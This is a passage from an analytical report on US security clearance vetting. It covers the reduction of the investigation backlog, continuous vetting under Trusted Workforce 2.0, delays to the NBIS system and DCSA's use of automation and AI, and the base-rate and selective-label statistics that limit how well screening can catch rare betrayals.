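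The National Background Investigations Bureau also sent teams to places with many pending cases, so that investigators could do several interviews in one trip. In 2018 it tried this at two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. The 606 cases chosen at Los Alamos involved about 10,500 separate items, such as interviews and record searches. The bureau reported that by early May investigators had completed 77 per cent of these items, including 537 interviews with applicants, and 91 per cent of the 6,311 items at Sandia. There was no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much of this work they would have done anyway, but grouping the interviews must have reduced travel.

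Changes in the rules helped too. A June 2018 government memorandum on reducing the inventory let agencies put off some reinvestigations if a fresh form and automated checks raised no concerns, and let investigators do more interviews by phone or video. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the inventory fell after the memorandum, from almost 715,000 cases in January 2018 to about 565,000 in February 2019. The inventory had already peaked two months before the memorandum, but the decline later sped up, from 3,000–4,000 cases a week in late 2018 to about 7,000 a week in the first half of 2019.

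Most of the 2018–19 decline came before the bureau moved to the Pentagon, so the transfer can't explain much of it. The inventory was down to about 528,000 by March 2019, according to GAO's *Government-wide Personnel Security Clearance Process*, and the bureau became part of the new DCSA at the start of October 2019. Congress had ordered the Department of Defense to take back its own investigations, about 70 per cent of the caseload, and the administration decided to move the whole bureau. Phalen, who led both organisations through the change, told reporters that the goal was never zero, because the agency needed a working inventory of "roughly 200,000" to stay on time, according to GovCIO Media's *NBIB Drastically Cuts Backlog Amid Merger with DOD*.

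### Less checking or faster checking?

Phalen listed the bureau's measures but didn't say how many cases each one removed from the backlog, so any split of the reduction between doing less work and working faster is an estimate.

Reinvestigations made up about a third of the fall in pending clearance cases over the first six months. The National Background Investigations Bureau's *NBIB Security Clearance Investigations FY18 Q4* lists 288,827 initial investigations and 178,500 reinvestigations pending on 1 October 2018. Since March, initial investigations had fallen by about 51,000 and reinvestigations by about 27,500. The one-third share understates the effect of deferring reinvestigations, because each one that an agency put off also freed an investigator to work on an initial investigation.

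The share looks similar over the longer run. The reported inventory fell by about 625,000, from about 725,000 in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the later one covers only initial cases.

- **Initial clearance cases** fell by at least 240,000, from 340,000 in March 2018 to no more than 100,000. This is a real improvement for people waiting to start work.
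- **Reinvestigations** account for about 206,000, a third of the total. The government has largely stopped doing them, in favour of the continuous vetting described in the next section, and the headline figure no longer includes the few that remain.
- **Record checks, suitability and credential cases** make up most of the rest, up to about 180,000. Some of this may be faster work and some may be a change in what DCSA counts.

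Roughly a third of the fall in the backlog came from dropping a type of check, at least 38 per cent came from getting through initial cases, and the rest could have come from either. The initial cases may also have become quicker partly because investigators did less on each one, for example by interviewing people by video instead of visiting them. In 2017 GAO found that the government still had no agreed measure of the quality of investigations, so nobody could tell whether a video interview was as good as a visit or missed things.

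### The inventory since 2019

Warner described the backlog in July 2024 as down to "a steady state of about 200,000". By then it was rising again.

| Date | Pending cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 190,000 | GAO |
| September 2017 | 709,000 | GAO |
| April 2018 | 725,000 | Phalen |
| December 2018 | 605,000 | Phalen |
| June 2019 | 424,000 | ExecutiveGov |
| September 2024 | just over 290,000 | Overbaugh |
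| July–September 2024 | 259,000 | Performance Accountability Council |
| January 2026 | about 100,000 | Overbaugh |
| April–June 2026 | 121,000 | Performance Accountability Council |

The two figures for 2024 probably differ because of what they include. The Performance Accountability Council's series has counted only initial cases since early 2022, and the council notes that reinvestigations and other types have averaged 10 per cent of the total since then. If 259,000 is 90 per cent of the total, the total is about 288,000, close to Overbaugh's 290,000. Neither he nor the council confirms this explanation. If it is right, his comparison between 290,000 and 100,000 slightly overstates the agency's progress, because the later figure covers only initial cases. The council's series shows a fall of about 61 per cent, which is still very large for 16 months.

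Dropping reinvestigations contributed little to this second decline. The council's series doesn't count them, and in early 2025 agencies were scheduling only 7,716 a quarter, too few to have occupied many investigators. The council credits efforts to make the work more efficient. Cuts to the federal workforce may have reduced demand, but the total number of investigation activities in fiscal 2025 was only slightly lower than the 2.7 million DCSA's director reported for 2023.

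The inventory began to grow again in 2026. The council blames a surge in requests from the military and other agencies, and follow-up work on alerts from continuous vetting, the automated checks that replaced reinvestigations. Pending follow-up cases tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. The council's supplementary figures put the whole inventory at over 152,000 in that quarter, compared with 121,000 in its main report. The follow-up cases would account for most of the gap if only the larger number includes them.

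### What a queue of 725,000 means for one person

An inventory can be converted into a waiting time with a simple formula, known in the study of queues as Little's law:

*average wait = cases pending ÷ cases completed per unit of time*

In fiscal 2025, DCSA conducted investigations at a rate of about one million a year, excluding quick criminal-history checks. At that rate, a queue of 725,000 means an average wait of about 265 days (725,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 365), and a queue of 100,000 means about 37 days.

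The formula is sound, but the result depends a lot on what counts as a case. In December 2018 the bureau was closing about 59,000 cases of all kinds a week, and at that pace 725,000 cases would take 86 days. Its rule of thumb that 180,000 cases were six weeks' work implies about 170 days. The actual averages that year were 132 days for Secret and 323 for Top Secret, so neither estimate would have been much use to an individual applicant.

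The reason is case mix. Quick record checks enter and leave the inventory within days, so they raise the number of completions without helping anyone who needs an interview. Slow cases stay much longer and so make up a larger share of the inventory than of completions. Top Secret investigations were about 14 per cent of the million or so investigations in fiscal 2025. High-risk investigations, the category that includes them, took an average of 157 days in the last quarter of that year. This implies that about 61,000 Top Secret cases were pending at any time, which would be well over a third of the inventory of 162,000.

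The formula also assumes a stable queue. When the queue is shrinking, cases that finish today entered it when it was longer, so reported times fall later than the queue does. In the first three months of 2026, with about 100,000 cases pending, the average completed Top Secret investigation had still taken 108 days.

### Current times and a stricter yardstick

Until 2026 the government reported how long its fastest 90 per cent of cases took, a practice dating from the 2004 law. The council now reports the average time for all cases and has set much tighter goals. The change greatly affects whether DCSA appears to be succeeding.

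| Investigation time, April–June 2026 | Fastest 90% | Goal | All cases | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk (includes Secret) | 49 days | 40 days | 57 days | 15 days |
| High risk (includes Top Secret) | 67 days | 80 days | 82 days | 45 days |

DCSA comfortably met its goal for Top Secret clearances under the old method, but under the new one it took nearly twice as long as its goal for Top Secret and almost four times as long for Secret.

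If the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk investigations averaged 67 days and the full set averaged 82, the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days. The equivalent for moderate-risk cases is about 129 days. These slowest cases are likely to be the complicated ones, such as those of people with relatives abroad or disputed debts, and the headline statistics left them out for two decades.

Applicants would still have to wait even if investigators cleared their whole queue, because adjudication follows investigation. Adjudication alone took 40 days for high-risk cases in the summer of 2025, against a goal of 15. The whole process, from the first request for information to the final decision, took 148 days for the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases in the first quarter of 2026, against a goal of 75. Czyz told Congress that the equivalent figure for initial Top Secret clearances had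 been 206 days a year earlier.

The council estimates from incomplete agency data that about 80 per cent of people can start work after a preliminary determination, without waiting for the final decision. In the spring of 2026, preliminary determinations for high-risk posts took an average of 24 days.

All these times may be inaccurate. For the same quarter, the Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 67 days for high-risk investigations and 49 for moderate-risk ones, while its supplementary figures give 60 and 40. GAO's 2025 audit found that 86 per cent of the agency timeliness data it checked was inaccurate, with a third of it off by more than 20 per cent, as the council acknowledged. The improvement since 2018 is far too big to result from bad data, but a change of a week or two from one quarter to the next might.

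## Continuous vetting and the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform

For decades the government reinvestigated clearance holders on a schedule, traditionally every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. Between investigations it relied on clearance holders to report their own problems, and on colleagues and supervisors to report anything they noticed. Someone cleared at the Secret level in 2008 could go bankrupt in 2010 and spend a night in jail in 2012, and an investigator might not look at either until 2018. The backlog made these gaps longer.

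In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee with a Secret clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested him in 2010 for firing a gun in his flat, but he had held his clearance since 2008 and wasn't due for another investigation for years. The case helped persuade officials that they needed to check clearance holders between investigations.

A fixed schedule also lets people predict roughly when the next investigation will come, so someone in financial trouble can put their accounts in order just before it.

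### From continuous evaluation to continuous vetting

The government's first remedy, during the 2010s, was continuous evaluation. Computers searched for new records on clearance holders between reinvestigations, which continued. Continuous vetting, introduced with Trusted Workforce 2.0, replaces reinvestigations. The government also intends continuous vetting to cover its whole workforce, including people in public trust and low-risk jobs.

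The Performance Accountability Council describes continuous vetting as a mix of automated record checks, information from the person's own agency, and further investigation at set times or after particular events. Continuous evaluation already did largely the same record checks, and the use of the two names still overlaps. In September 2026 the Department of Energy reported that nearly 121,000 cleared employees were in its own "continuous evaluation" systems and DCSA's service, according to Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026).

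Periodic reinvestigation formally ended in 2026. On 19 May DCSA (2026) announced that contractors' employees in national security posts would no longer need it, and at the end of June the agency stopped offering it to almost everyone else. The change made little difference, because agencies had scheduled only 73 reinvestigations in that final quarter.

Smith reports that contractors' employees at every clearance level instead file questionnaire updates every five years. For those with a Secret clearance, that is twice as often as under the ten-year cycle.

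### From a new record to a decision

An agency enrols a person in continuous vetting once an adjudicator has made a favourable final decision. Under ODNI's management standards, only one agency enrols each person, even if she works for two, which avoids duplicate checks. This is normally the agency that has vetted her at the highest level, and it must notify the others of any alert. The enrolling agency must also withdraw her from the checks when she stops working for the government.

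After someone is enrolled, computers search for new records about them. The searches cover criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records, according to CDO Magazine's *DCSA to Harness AI for Federal Vetting Expansion* (2024). The government also draws on credit reports and records of foreign travel.

"Continuous" is a slight exaggeration, but some sources do work by subscription. The agency registers the person once, and the record-keeper notifies the agency when something changes. In the FBI's Rap Back service, for example, the FBI keeps the person's fingerprints on file and notifies the agency if a police force later submits matching prints after an arrest.

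Computers have to search other sources at intervals, so a new debt or court case may go unnoticed until the next search. ODNI sets out the required checks in an appendix to its investigative standards, but public descriptions of the system generally omit how often computers search each source.

When a new record produces an alert, an analyst first has to establish that it concerns the right person. Fingerprints nearly always settle this, but a court record with only a name and a date of birth does not, because among several million people, many will share both with a stranger. The analyst also checks whether the government already knew about the event, since clearance holders have to report arrests, serious debts and foreign travel themselves.

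The analyst then judges how urgent the alert is. ODNI requires agencies to act immediately on any alert that points to an imminent and serious threat to the person, to other people or to a facility. Most alerts are much less serious. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one recent quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It classed 92 per cent as low risk, 6 per cent as medium and 2 per cent, or about 10,000 alerts, as high.

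That total is hard to reconcile with the figures for DCSA's service. Czyz told Congress that alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 by the spring of 2025. One department is unlikely to have had five times as many a year later, so the two figures probably count different things. One may include every match in a database and the other only those that remained after a first check.

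GAO found that agencies' data on continuous vetting was as unreliable as their timeliness data, with 86 per cent of it inaccurate or incomplete. GAO told Congress that it expected to publish two reviews of continuous vetting in autumn 2026, which may provide better figures.

If an alert could affect the person's eligibility, investigators look into it, for example by getting the police report or interviewing her. An adjudicator then applies the same guidelines as for a new applicant and has the same options short of refusal. If none of those options is enough, the adjudicator can start the process of revoking her clearance.

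### One arrest, from the roadside to the adjudicator

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example got her Top Secret clearance and has worked for the contractor for three years. Police in Virginia stop her car, find that she is over the alcohol limit and arrest her. They take her fingerprints, which go to the state and then to the FBI. If her agency has registered her with Rap Back, the match produces an alert.

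Under the Performance Accountability Council's timetable, contractors' employees were not due to start joining Rap Back until March 2026. If one of them was arrested before then, the government might have learned of it more slowly, through a later search of criminal records.

Because she works for a contractor, DCSA handles the case. An analyst confirms the match and checks whether she has reported the arrest. If she told her company's security officer on Monday morning and the company passed it on, the alert confirms what DCSA already knows. If she kept quiet, DCSA has to consider both the arrest and her failure to report it.

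A first arrest for drink-driving is unlikely to count as an emergency, so the clearance holder would probably keep her access while DCSA collects the police and court records and perhaps sends an investigator to interview her. The adjudicator would consider Guideline G, on alcohol, and Guideline J, on criminal conduct. If she had concealed the arrest, Guideline E, on personal conduct, would apply too.

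If she reported the incident promptly and had no similar incidents before or since, she would usually keep the clearance, perhaps with a formal warning. DCSA would be much more likely to send her a statement of reasons if the investigator discovered two earlier arrests in another state and a diagnosis of alcohol dependence for which she had refused treatment. She would then have the same right to a hearing as an applicant.

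Even a harmless alert can delay someone's career while it remains unresolved. LaToya Coleman, who runs enterprise security at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. She asked DCSA for expected processing times and wanted companies' security officers to help resolve alerts. Tom Giancoli of DCSA said the agency was collecting more information on how it handles alerts and had trouble contacting some of the people concerned.

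ODNI's rules may add to these delays. When someone moves to an agency that will vet them at a higher level, the new agency must resolve any alert that the old agency left open.

### What record checks miss

Record checks only find events that leave a trace in a database the government searches. They will not show that an employee is furious about a missed promotion, owes money to a friend or has coffee every week with a foreign intelligence officer. Foreign police may never report an arrest to the United States, and some American police forces and courts are slow to send records to national databases.

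Continuous vetting also doesn't cover what people do with classified information at work. Someone who downloads 10,000 documents on a Sunday won't set off an alert. Agencies have separate insider-threat programmes that monitor computers and networks for this kind of behaviour, and they have to combine the two sources to get a full picture of a person.

Most agencies also make little use of social media. A 2016 directive, SEAD 5, lets them collect public posts, but many lack the staff and expertise to do it, according to ClearanceJobs' blog.

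The government also lost useful interviews when it gave up reinvestigations. At the Top Secret level, an investigator used to go back every few years and talk to people who knew the clearance holder. Under continuous vetting, these interviews mostly happen only if something prompts them. The five-year questionnaire covers some of the same matters, such as foreign contacts, but it relies on the clearance holder's own answers.

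The government has therefore replaced occasional thorough investigations with frequent shallow checks. The checks are clearly better for detecting an arrest or a bankruptcy, but they could be worse for detecting a gradual change in someone's loyalties, which a colleague might notice years before it produced any record.

### Three tiers and five scenarios

Trusted Workforce 2.0 also reduces the number of tiers for initial investigations from five to three. The old system has separate investigations for public trust positions and for clearances, while the new tiers are based on the level of risk. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (2026), a guide on the job board ClearedJobs.Net, places both high-risk public trust positions and Top Secret clearances in the new high tier.

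| Old tier | Who goes through it | New tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People in low-risk jobs | Low |
| 2 | People in moderate-risk public trust positions | Moderate |
| 3 | People who need Secret, Confidential or L | Moderate |
| 4 | People in high-risk public trust positions | High |
| 5 | People who need Top Secret, SCI or Q | High |

In principle, this should make it easier to move between the two kinds of work. If a benefits official in a moderate-risk public trust position took a job that requires a Secret clearance, they would need a new decision but not a whole new investigation.

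In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to conduct investigations under the new standards. Another agency has also switched, four more are seeking approval, and the Performance Accountability Council wants all of them to offer the new investigations by September 2027. Until then, most people will still go through one of the five old tiers.

ODNI divides all vetting into five scenarios, so that agencies don't repeat work someone has already done:

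- **Initial vetting** is for people the government has not fully vetted before.
- **Continuous vetting** applies for as long as they work for the government.
- **An upgrade** takes someone to a higher level.
- **Transfer of trust** lets a vetted person move to another organisation at the same level or a lower one.
- **Re-establishment of trust** is for people who left government work and want to return.

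Transfer of trust is the new name for much of what people used to call reciprocity. It takes about two days within the Department of War, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which can't yet measure it reliably across the government. Smith reports that reciprocity for continuous vetting remains limited for moves that involve intelligence agencies, and that contractors may have to submit a new questionnaire if they can't verify someone's enrolment.

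The new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire merges three forms that the government has used for more than 30 years. Its questions are simpler, and it should eventually fill in answers the government already has. DCSA began using it for five-year updates in April 2026 and had collected just over 300 questionnaires by the end of June. The council wants it in use for every kind of vetting by September 2027.

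### Automated approval and AI

A shared software service called eVetting approves cases with no issues or only low-risk issues, using fixed rules that ODNI and OPM have agreed on. DCSA first used it for Secret cases and extended it to moderate-risk public trust positions in early 2026. According to the Performance Accountability Council, people whose public trust cases qualify can start work more than 20 days sooner, and adjudicators have more time for difficult cases.

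Because the rules are fixed, an auditor can find out exactly why the software approved someone. But the software depends entirely on the investigation, so if the investigator missed a serious problem, the person's file will look as clean as anyone else's.

DCSA has also started using AI on case material, and the AI will be harder to audit than a list of rules. In DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026), an official says the agency is trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. One such decision might be whether a page in a long file is relevant to a guideline.

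The speed-up is the agency's own claim and is not evidence of accuracy. A human reviewer can reject a concern that the AI raised by mistake, but would have trouble noticing one it missed. To estimate how often the AI misses concerns, DCSA would need people to read a sample of files in full and compare their findings with the AI's.

DCSA's insider-threat centre also uses AI to identify people who may become a risk. Its director, James Shappell, told an industry webinar that the centre combines AI with "structured professional judgment" tools, which guide an expert through a set list of risk factors. He too stressed that a human would remain involved, MeriTalk reports.

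The agency's plans for AI in polygraph examinations are less clear. Presentation slides from 2021 to 2025 show that DCSA, the Air Force and academic laboratories had been working on AI to detect deceptive speech and analyse sentiment, according to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). In July 2026 a Pentagon official still defended the approach as a "force multiplier" for investigators.

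A few months later, DCSA said its current research on modernising the polygraph involved no generative AI, facial analysis or vocal analysis. It did not address the models meant to detect deception in people's words, and it declined to explain the change. The wider polygraph project, including AI "scoring algorithms", costs $31 million, according to budget documents.

### Progress by mid-2026

The Performance Accountability Council's report for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) shows that the reform has largely reached people with clearances but not the rest of the workforce.

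| Measure | April–June 2026 | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole workforce in continuous vetting | 78% | Everyone by September 2028 |
| Non-sensitive public trust staff in continuous vetting | 54% | Everyone by September 2025 |
| Agencies that use eVetting | 39 | 68 by October 2026 |
| New questionnaires collected | Just over 300 | All vetting by September 2027 |

People in national security positions are already in continuous vetting, so the 22 per cent not yet enrolled are mainly in public trust and low-risk jobs. DCSA doesn't plan to start enrolling low-risk staff until the summer of 2027. The gap is therefore less of a risk to secrets than it first appears, though public trust employees may still handle tax records or benefit payments.

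The share of public trust staff enrolled had stalled at about 35 per cent early in the year, when several large agencies struggled to add their people. It then rose by 19 percentage points in one quarter, and the Department of Homeland Security has agreed to speed up its own enrolment. Some of the next increase may come from a smaller total rather than new enrolments, because the council has asked agencies for new headcounts after the cuts to the federal workforce.

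The council rated the reform "Poor" on risk management, the goal that includes continuous vetting. It had lowered the rating from "Fair" to "Poor" the quarter before. It left the rating unchanged despite the rise in enrolment because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late. This rating means the reform is well short of its targets or milestones. It does not measure how many untrustworthy people work for the government.

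The eVetting target also looks unlikely to be met. Only two agencies joined in the latest quarter, and at that rate the remaining 29 would take more than three and a half years to join.

### NBIS, the missing computer system

Many of these delays come from NBIS, the computer system that most federal agencies and more than 13,000 industry organisations are supposed to use for background investigations. The Pentagon started work on it in 2016, after the theft of OPM's files, and expected to finish in 2019.

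Czyz testified that the Defense Information Systems Agency, a Pentagon technology agency, led the project until DCSA took over in October 2020. DCSA planned to deliver the system's initial capabilities by the end of fiscal 2023 and switch off the old systems a year later. It missed both dates and paused development in early 2024.

When work resumed, DCSA dropped its plan to build everything from scratch. It is now moving the data to the cloud and modernising the old systems' code. It expects to finish by September 2027 and to switch off the old infrastructure during fiscal 2028, about nine years after NBIS was due.

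The cost comes to about $4.6 billion. The Pentagon spent $2.4 billion of that up to fiscal 2024, with about $1.1 billion going to develop NBIS and $1.3 billion to keep the old systems running. The other $2.2 billion is a forecast for fiscal 2025 to 2031 and covers both finishing and maintaining the systems.

GAO considers the latest cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. DCSA has not identified a critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay would push back the finish date. It also has not calculated the likelihood of finishing on time. Programme officials replied that they use Agile methods, in which developers work in short cycles and revise their plans as they go, and that a critical path would misrepresent and constrain the work.

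This is partly right, since detailed plans for software several years ahead are often unrealistic. But in April 2025 the programme had promised to meet GAO's standards for a reliable schedule, and by January 2026 at least 46 per cent of the reform's NBIS-related milestones had slipped again. After so many missed dates, the September 2027 date is best treated as unreliable.

The delay holds up much of the rest of Trusted Workforce 2.0, which the council first planned to complete in fiscal 2026 and now expects to finish in fiscal 2028. Officials need NBIS to collect reliable figures on preliminary determinations and transfers between agencies, and are counting on it to automate more of the simple decisions. In the meantime, DCSA has to process a growing number of alerts on older systems. When Czyz testified in February 2026, the systems DCSA had inherited from OPM were still on OPM's network,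 more than ten years after intruders stole the files.

Continuous vetting is also incomplete. The government is introducing it in three versions, 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0, and the later ones use more data sources. People in national security positions are covered by version 1.5. The Performance Accountability Council expects to move them to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, but only if NBIS is ready. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations in June 2026, so clearance holders will go at least 15 months, and possibly well over two years, without either reinvestigations or the full version of continuous vetting.

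## The arithmetic of screening for rare betrayals

Continuous vetting produces many more warnings about cleared staff than periodic reinvestigation did. The value of a warning depends partly on how rare betrayal is, and simple probability theory is enough to work out how, without any data on spies.

### Bayes' rule

The calculation uses four quantities:

- The **base rate** (*b*) is the share of the population who will betray their trust.
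- **Sensitivity** (*s*) is the share of those people whom the screen flags.
- The **false positive rate** (*f*) is the share of everyone else whom the screen flags by mistake.
- **Predictive value** is the share of flagged people who will go on to betray.

Sensitivity and predictive value are easy to confuse. If a screen flags 80 per cent of spies, it sounds as if 80 per cent of the people it flags are spies, but the second number can be hundreds of times smaller. Bayes' rule connects the two. In words, predictive value is the number of people flagged correctly divided by the number flagged at all. In symbols:

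*predictive value = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))*

### Four million people, 400 betrayers

Suppose the government screens four million people, roughly the number who are actually cleared, and one in 10,000 of them will betray a secret. The screen flags 80 per cent of the betrayers and 5 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented for the example.

| | Will betray | Will not betray | Total |
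|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 199,980 | 200,300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 3,799,620 | 3,799,700 |
| Total | 400 | 3,999,600 | 4,000,000 |

Only one flagged person in 626 will betray anything. The flag is informative, since a betrayer is 16 times as likely as anybody else to be flagged (80 ÷ 5). But betrayal is so rare that it remains unlikely even after a 16-fold increase.

Catching more spies barely changes this. Even if the screen flagged all 400 betrayers, only one flag in 501 would be right. Cutting the false positive rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent instead helps much more, making one flag in 126 right. For half the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only about one honest person in 12,500.

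The screen judges about 95 per cent of the four million correctly, whereas a government that trusted everybody would judge about 99.99 per cent correctly. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test has to beat the decisions one could make from the base rate alone. That standard treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a missed spy may do far more harm than a false alarm. By a fairer standard, the screen is worth using if catching one betrayer justifies about 625 false alarms. Whether it does depends on what happens to the people flagged.

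Nobody knows the true base rate. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) leaves it to judgement, and convictions are a poor guide. Wiskoff (1987), in *Personnel Security and Reliability*, cites a press count of at least 20 Americans convicted of stealing national secrets since January 1984, compared with four in the four years before. About 4.3 million people held clearances in 1985. Even if all 20 were among them, that is one in 215,000, and at that rate only about one flag in 13,400 would be correct. But Wiskoff, a psychologist at the Pentagon's research centre for personnel security, thought the rise came from better detection rather than more spying. If so, the number of convictions depends as much on how well spies are detected as on how many there are.

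### Adding a second check

Suppose the government adds a second check, as good as the first and independent of it. Independence means that, among honest people, those who fail the first check are no more likely than others to fail the second, and that the same is true among betrayers. The government must then decide whether to act on anyone who fails either check or only on those who fail both.

| Rule | Betrayers caught | Betrayers missed | Honest people flagged | Flags that are right |
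|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 320 | 80 | 199,980 | 1 in 626 |
| Both checks | 256 | 144 | 9,999 | 1 in 40 |
| Either check | 384 | 16 | 389,961 | 1 in 1,017 |

Requiring both flags removes 95 per cent of the false alarms, but 64 more betrayers get through. If a third check were required on the same terms, about 29 per cent of flags would be correct, but almost half the betrayers would be missed. Accepting either of the first two flags misses very few betrayers but means investigating nearly 400,000 honest people.

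Using the second check only on people who failed the first would still require 200,300 extra investigations, more than the 142,800 that DCSA did at the Top Secret level in all of fiscal 2025.

Real checks are also rarely independent. An honest applicant with relatives abroad may raise concerns on the questionnaire, in the interview and in the travel records, all for the same reason. If honest people who failed the first check had a 25 per cent chance of failing the second, instead of 5 per cent, only one in 196 people who failed both would be a spy. A well-rehearsed story may also get a spy through both checks. Two checks help most when they cover different things, such as a person's finances and what they download at work.

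### Why a poor predictor can still be useful

Schneier argues in *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* that false positives make tests for rare events useless, and applies the argument to a programme for spotting terrorists among air travellers. In his example, if one traveller in a million is a terrorist, only about one flag in 62,500 would be correct.

Investigators have months rather than minutes to complete a clearance investigation, and a flag normally leads to more questions, not dismissal. If they followed up every flag, they would concentrate on 5 per cent of the workforce and have a chance of finding 80 per cent of the betrayers, which is a much better use of their time than picking people at random.

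This reply is correct but incomplete, because the follow-up is a second check that produces its own errors. If it led to wrongful refusal for one honest person in 20, about 10,000 people would lose their clearances to stop at most 320 betrayers. The rule that doubt counts against the applicant makes wrongful refusals more common. Even people who are eventually cleared may have waited months for a job.

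The other defence of vetting is that it mostly looks for problems such as carelessness, debt and crime, rather than for spies. These problems are all far more common than espionage, so an equally accurate check raises fewer false alarms for each real case it finds. Wiskoff says the investigative system was not fundamentally designed to uncover spies, and criticises it instead for being too crude at finding the traits and misconduct that make people vulnerable to recruitment.

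In 1984–85 the American armed forces gave more than 130,000 applicants the Armed Services Applicant Profile, a questionnaire about their schooling, jobs, habits and hobbies. By June 1986, 3,275 of those who enlisted had also been through a full background investigation. About 12 per cent of these were "issue cases", meaning that the investigator found something potentially damaging and had to look into it further. Researchers developed a scoring system using half of this group and tested it on the other half.

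In the test half, 23.6 per cent of the lowest-scoring fifth were issue cases, compared with 4.4 per cent of the highest-scoring fifth. Rejecting the lowest fifth would have removed about 42 per cent of the issue cases (the sensitivity) and about 17 per cent of the other people (the false positive rate). This is far worse than the invented screen, but nearly one flag in four was right because issue cases were so common. With the same error rates and 400 betrayers among four million people, about one flag in 4,100 would be right.

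The questionnaire predicted what investigators would find, which is different from predicting how people would behave afterwards. The most predictive questions were about tobacco. Screening for common problems protects secrets only to the extent that those problems lead to leaks. Carelessness leads to leaks directly, but the risk from debt depends on how many debtors would ever sell a secret, and we can't get that number from Bayes' rule.

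### What would the refused have done?

Researchers would measure predictive validity by comparing the government's judgements about people with what those people later did. But someone refused a clearance never gets the chance to abuse it, so nobody can tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors confirm the disease only in patients they chose to examine further. Lenders find out whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests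 on approved borrowers misrepresent a credit model's accuracy across all applicants.

The cleanest solution is to admit people regardless of their results. In 1943–44 the Army Air Forces' Aviation Psychology Program did this with 1,143 recruits, 42 per cent of whom would normally have been rejected for low scores (Cucina and Bowling, 2016, *John C. Flanagan's Contributions Within and Beyond I-O Psychology*). They took the usual aptitude tests, then all went to pilot training, scattered among the regular cadets so that nobody could tell them apart. The men with higher scores were more likely to finish training and had fewer accidents.

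No government will give secrets to people it suspects, and it would learn little about betrayal from a study of this size anyway. About 480 of these men would normally have been turned away. If 480 people who would have been refused a clearance were given one, and they betrayed at the flagged group's rate of one in 626, we would expect less than one betrayal. A workable study would have to measure something more common, such as mishandled documents.

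When people are admitted by mistake or by exception, their later records can substitute for an experiment on screening. A scoring error in the aptitude test that the armed forces adopted in 1976 let in ineligible recruits, and *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted* examined how they did. The forces also grant "moral waivers" to recruits with arrests or past drug use. Wiskoff compared 9,173 people who had waivers with 89,216 who didn't. All had enlisted between 1980 and 1982 and undergone a background investigation. The waiver group had twice the rate of issue cases (16.9 per cent against 8.5), but the two groups were equally likely to be discharged as unsuitable. Recruiters had chosen whom to request waivers for, so the waiver group may have been better than its records suggested.

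The closest equivalent for clearances may be people who worked on an interim clearance and then failed the full investigation. They had access for months, and their security records from that time should exist.

Another approach relies on some officials being stricter than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction. Researchers start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge and remove those an algorithm rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how the remaining defendants behave with how those released by the stricter judge behave. For clearances, an agency could assign files to adjudicators at random and compare the rates of later security violations among the people each one cleared. If the people cleared by strict adjudicators did no better, the extra refusals would not have screened out riskier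 people.

This works only where officials disagree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail, even when researchers can see everything the decision-maker saw. If every adjudicator refuses current drug users, as the Bond Amendment requires, researchers have no outcomes to learn from. If adjudicators rely on something that was not recorded, such as how a person came across at a hearing, researchers may be able to establish only a range of possible answers, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows for algorithms in general.

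### Why cleared people are hard to tell apart

Researchers could instead study only people who got clearances and test whether those with more worrying files cause more trouble. But vetting has already removed the worst cases, so the people who remain are more alike, and any link between their files and their conduct will look weaker than it is among applicants. This problem is called range restriction.

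Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, show the size of the effect by simulating 1,000 applicants to a medical school. The school adds each applicant's test score to their school grades and admits the top 20 per cent. The correlation between test score and later success is 0.57 among all applicants but 0.37 among those admitted, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

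Part of the drop occurs because admission created a link between test scores and grades. The two were unrelated among applicants but strongly negatively correlated (−0.71) among those admitted, because anyone weak on one had to be strong on the other. The whole-person concept works in much the same way. An applicant with large debts gets a clearance only if the rest of the file is reassuring, so debt could look harmless among clearance holders even if it is a danger sign among applicants.

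Formulas can correct for this, and the better ones came close to the true figure in the simulation. But they require data on how widely scores vary among all applicants and among those selected, and adjudicators don't give scores. Corrections can also go too far. In a 2023 article on hiring tests, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue that psychologists overcorrected for decades by applying adjustments from studies of applicants to studies of existing staff. With newer data and more cautious corrections, their estimate of how well cognitive ability tests predict job performance fell by 0.20. Anyone who blames a weak result on range restriction should therefore show how much restriction there was.

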